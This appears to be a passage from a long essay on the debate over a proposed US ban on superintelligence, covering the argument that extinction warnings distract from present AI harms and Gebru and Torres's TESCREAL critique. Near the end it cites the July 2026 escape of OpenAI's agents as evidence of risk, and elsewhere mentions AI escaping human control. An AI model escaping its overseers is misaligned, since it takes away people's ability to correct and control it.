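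The suspicion of capture applies more strongly to the Act's approval rules. A company with hundreds of lawyers can prepare a submission to a new federal department more easily than a university laboratory, and industry veterans might run the department. People who share Gebru's worry could therefore accept the prohibition but distrust the licensing.

Gebru's remedy, liability under existing law, divides people whose views are otherwise close to hers. Wimbish and Dayen also want to use existing laws, but Kak does not think they are enough. In August Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations by state prosecutors that it had designed addictive products it knew to be harmful to children. Kak said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and that the harm had included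 suicides. This problem is worse for an existential risk, because nobody would be left to sue, so relying on liability makes sense only if one agrees with Gebru that the risk is not real.

Hanna instead objects that a ban on superintelligence forbids an imaginary product and leaves corporate power alone. Tegmark had said on the Sanders panel that people could stop superintelligence and still enjoy "all the great upsides of AI". Hanna took this to mean that he was not concerned about democratic backsliding or the consolidation of power in a few companies, and would be content with the same companies as long as they built something else.

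She is right about the prohibition by itself, because a company that obeyed it could keep its data centres, existing models and government contracts. But the prohibition can pass alongside laws against other things, and Sanders has proposed several.

Her objection is also hard to reconcile with the hype argument. If companies raise money by promising superintelligence, as the critics say, then a law against building it would end that promise and much of the funding, even if superintelligence is impossible. The critics could reply that a bill likely to fail gives the companies credibility without hurting them.

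### Whether warnings distract the public

The distraction argument is older than the campaign for a ban. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people discuss catastrophic risks, responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suspects that the distraction is deliberate. In 1953, American cigarette companies responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies achieve a similar delay by filling the debate with talk of future risks.

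If warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms, people who read them should worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics.

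Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The existential news items raised the capability rating for catastrophic outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the capability rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant once the researchers had corrected for the 69 hypotheses they were testing.

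One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and the results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

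The experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. A rating scale also lets someone score every danger highly, while a newspaper editor or a Senate committee has to choose which dangers to focus on.

### Whether warnings distract institutions

Most of the critics worry mainly about institutions, which have limited time and money. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" in AI governance between documented harms and speculative risks. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss that claim alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and leave the institutional question open. Distraction may not be the cause of such a gap, since governments might have neglected the same harms even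 if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to sort papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by research agenda. They found 2,959 papers purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 on both. About 83% of collaborations were within ethics or within safety.

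Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument without judging it, and their counts cannot show how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety field. Still, safety has not pushed ethics out of these conferences. The "safety" papers also include work on the reliability of ordinary systems, so fewer of them concern existential risk than the total suggests. The two fields together made up only about 6% of the 102,329 papers in the original collection, so more research on present harms could come from the other 94%.

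The evidence on legislative time is weaker. When Sanders complained that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat from AI, Bender and Hanna answered that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums had been entirely about it. This is a fair correction, but it does little to show distraction, because it leaves eight forums for everything else.

Phillips unintentionally gives the critics a better example. He cites the UK's AI Security Institute as an independent body that takes the danger seriously, and says it has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. This fits the distraction argument because one agency replaced one set of concerns with another, though the fit is imperfect because cyberattacks are also a present danger.

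Maréchal said that effective altruists, whose movement prioritises existential risk, were putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. This spending would distract from work on surveillance or labour rights only if their donors would otherwise have paid for that work, and many of them probably would not have.

Almost any campaign can face the same charge. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the fight over data centres, which many of the critics support, obscures the power of AI companies. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

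### Substitution or addition in Sanders's record

Senator Sanders is a useful test because he has campaigned on both kinds of risk. In 2023 he proposed a four-day week for workers who use AI, and in October 2025 he proposed a "robot tax", according to The Spectator (2026). That December he became the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on new data centres.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres on 25 March 2026. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports that construction would stop until Congress had passed laws to limit the centres' environmental damage, keep them from raising utility bills, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. At the press conference Sanders talked about lonely teenagers, privacy, fake images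 of politicians and AI escaping human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026), he said the bill was also meant to slow AI's advance, so it addressed both AI's present harms and the fear of losing control of it.

The panel on existential risk came a month later. In June Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, aimed at the concentrated power that Hanna accused the ban advocates of ignoring. In August, three weeks before he announced the superintelligence ban, he was still promoting the moratorium on The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. By then New York had passed its own moratorium and fourteen other states had considered restrictions.

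Sanders added extinction risk to his legislative causes without dropping data centres, though nobody can know what else he would have done with the time. Hanna objected to his emphasis at the panel, where she said he mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. That trade-off is real because a speech, unlike a senator's list of bills, has a limited length.

Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, supports the moratorium but thinks Sanders otherwise responds to the industry's exaggerations, including the claim that AI will eliminate vast numbers of jobs. Ocasio-Cortez, in Marx's view, listens to experts and to victims of deepfakes. Maréchal, by contrast, praised Sanders's work on labour and thought he went wrong only when he turned to superintelligence. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* suggests how both could be partly right, since employers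 use the threat of replacement to make people accept lower pay and harder work, whether or not the software could do their jobs. If Marx is right about jobs, though, Sanders was already responding to hype with the robot tax, before he said anything about extinction.

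## The TESCREAL argument about where the goal comes from

The hype argument explains why a company with AI to sell would talk about superintelligence, but not why people hoped for it or feared it long before there was anything to sell. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, April 2024), Gebru and Torres trace both the hope and the fear to a group of related ideologies with roots in eugenics.

TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies, listed roughly in the order they appeared. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds. Extropianism is a libertarian variant from the late 1980s whose followers look forward to unlimited growth in intelligence, order and lifespan. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring on a "singularity", after which change is too fast for people to follow, and they want to help it along. In the version of cosmism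 that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

The last three are about how to think and what to value, and someone could adopt any of them without wanting to live forever or leave the planet. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with limited resources, and at first concentrated on global poverty. Longtermism gives priority to the far future because so many people might live in it.

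### Why treat seven ideologies as one

Gebru and Torres begin with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and those they considered unfit to have none. California began forced sterilisations in 1909 and continued until 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia's guide to their paper.

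A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument that follows. Supporters of this second wave say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres do not believe them. Gebru and Torres's evidence includes 1996 messages from an Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100.

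Several of the seven ideologies also share people and funders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an Extropian, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and supplied longtermism with its central calculation. Yudkowsky was an Extropian and a singularitarian before he founded LessWrong. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research institute and invested early in DeepMind. The companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, provided $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

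Finally, the seven ideologies all envision a future in which technology brings either paradise or extinction. Torres, who grew up evangelical and was a transhumanist before turning against the movement, compares it to a religion that promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens".

### From the history to present harms

Gebru and Torres then argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Their claim is about the people who set that goal and paid for it, not everyone working on AGI, and they accept that many researchers have never noticed the connection.

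Gebru and Torres explain who revived and financed the goal of general intelligence better than they explain where it came from. The evidence for their account of the revival is good. When Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI in 2007, general intelligence was an unpopular subject among AI researchers. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term "AGI", and Goertzel said his aim was "transhuman AGI". But the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth project, written two years before Huxley's essay, already aimed at machines that could perform the most advanced human thought.

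They argue that pursuing AGI does harm now, even if nobody achieves it. A company that wants one system to do everything needs enormous models, with the energy costs criticized in the Stochastic Parrots paper, and more data than anyone can check. The publishers of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training image generators, withdrew it in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material was found in it. OpenAI's filters depended on Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

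Power becomes concentrated partly because investors believe the promise that one system will soon do everything. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, which makes translation software for Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. The big companies' models performed poorly in those languages. This example supports Gebru and Torres well because investors' belief in the promise caused the damage.

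The low wages paid in Kenya are weaker evidence for the TESCREAL argument. Any company selling a chatbot to the public needs filters and has a reason to pay little for them, whatever its leaders believe about the singularity. A model trained on the web will absorb the web's prejudices even if its makers have none. Showing that eugenic ideas caused these harms would require evidence that companies without such ideas behave better.

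### Systems with defined tasks

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can say which safety tests would be enough for a system that is supposed to do any task in any circumstances, because its uses and acceptable errors are not defined. For a translation program, engineers can decide which languages it must handle, which mistakes would be dangerous and how often it may make them, and they can tell hospitals not to use it for prescriptions. Meta, by contrast, advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do other tasks. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had obtained authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

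Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems with defined tasks, whose safety they can specify and test. An engineer could agree with this recommendation without knowing the history of eugenics.

One reply is that evaluators can test a general system for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, without deciding what the system is for. These tests are useful, but they can rule out only the abilities that evaluators thought to test. A well-defined task is not enough for safety either. Face matching is well defined, but a government can use an accurate face-matching system to track protesters.

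As a law, the proposal would go further than a ban on superintelligence, because the general-purpose chatbots already on sale would not meet its requirements. It would also prevent superintelligence as a side effect, since a system better than people at nearly everything would not have a defined task. Anthony Aguirre has suggested wording for a ban that is close to what Gebru and Torres want. It would allow narrow tools but require proof of safety before general systems could go ahead. The Future of Life Institute would lift its proposed prohibition only after a scientific consensus that the work will be safe. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can adequately test a general system, that condition may be impossible to meet.

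### Two sides of one coin

Gebru and Torres call the predictions of utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin." Some people do believe in both. Bostrom, for example, argued in 2014 that "doom" was the default outcome of a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with ours, but also that people should build an aligned one.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna apply the phrase to two groups, doomers and boosters. According to the passage that Bender and colleagues reprinted in September 2026, both groups believe in an inevitable, autonomous and powerful AI that will be "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right".

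This describes some AI executives well. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded the AI company xAI a few months later. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticises AI safety for leaving Black people out of its idea of humanity. It adopts Gebru and Torres's account and argues that fear of an apocalypse spurs believers to build AGI first. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how two essays, one by Altman, make AGI seem inevitable. Altman's history of technology starts with people learning to "melt sand" and ends with AI, which makes the decisions of particular companies and investors look like the natural course of events.

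Gebru gave her own version of the argument in her November 2026 interview with Duran, where she also described the "coded message" that AI will be safe only if the right people control it. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She thinks billionaires dwell on dangers that could kill everyone because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them.

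A supporter of a ban cannot be sending the coded message. Sanders's bill would forbid everyone, including Musk and Altman, to build superintelligence, rather than give it to better people.

Ban advocates don't think superintelligence is inevitable, but they disagree on whether it would ultimately be beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's statement leaves open the possibility of building it one day, while Sanders proposes a permanent ban.

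The breadth of the "Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" that Bender and colleagues mocked is a problem for their theory. Steve Bannon has denounced transhumanism for years, and Sanders is a socialist who thinks technology billionaires have too much power. The religious leaders in the coalition are also unlikely converts to a movement that Torres describes as a rival faith. If people this different all want superintelligence banned, support for a ban cannot depend on holding TESCREAL beliefs.

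The critics could instead claim only that people in or near the TESCREAL bundle influenced Sanders. He heard Max Tegmark and David Krueger argue at his panel that AI could cause human extinction, and he held a public conversation with Yudkowsky in 2026. The forecast may well have reached him through such people. But that would only explain how he came to believe it, and he could reject everything else they believe and still want the ban.

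Torres has a better case against Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2000 that the singularity would be good and that people should help make it happen. Torres calls the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, a family dispute about timing, since both want a civilisation that spreads across many galaxies. They may share that final hope, but timing is most of the question for a legislator deciding whether to allow a data centre next year.

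### Whether the bundle holds together

The fullest reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the concept gets something right. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have much in common.

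Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. In the Religion News Service article, Brennan added that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or make everyone immortal.

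James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the TESCREAL concept from the left in a 2023 essay. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They disputed the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), where they defended a futurism that isn't "bourgeois". The existence of left-wing transhumanists counts against treating transhumanism as a billionaires' creed, but it does not show that the billionaires hold a different creed.

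It is unfair to call the argument about money a conspiracy theory, because it rests on recorded grants and investments and does not need a secret plan. The objection works better against the claim that the movement descends from eugenics. Huxley was also the first director of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and few people would call wildlife conservation a branch of eugenics for that reason. *TESCREAL*, Torres's encyclopedia entry, also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Gebru and Torres can partly answer this with the mailing list and the scoring system, which suggest that some of the old attitudes survived along with the old ideas. These examples are telling, but they do not establish how common such attitudes are at the companies building AI.

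Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores strands in the history of AI that do not fit. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it, saying that they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres told Religion News Service that the term was relatively new and that more people were using it, and that a movement so powerful and often racist was a good reason to be upset. This answers the complaint about tone but not the one about the missing history, and the number of people who use a term is little evidence that the history behind it is right.

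### The origin of the fear and the size of the risk

Galton also introduced the concept of correlation to statistics, and his being a eugenicist does not make it less useful. A belief about AI can likewise be true despite disreputable origins. Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies were driving the race to build AGI, and even a correct answer would not establish how likely a superintelligence is to escape control.

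Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who believed that figure and cared most about the far future might want to ban aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists don't campaign for that because they think other threats, including AI, are more likely to kill everyone. If they are wrong about AI, they have no longtermist reason to keep worrying about it.

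The history does matter when the evidence for a risk consists of expert opinion. If a hundred experts read the same forum, take money from the same funders and go to the same parties, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their views independently. But this weakens only one source of evidence. It gives no reason to think the risk is close to zero, and it doesn't affect other kinds of evidence, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

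Torres still considers AI dangerous. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In May 2026 Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".
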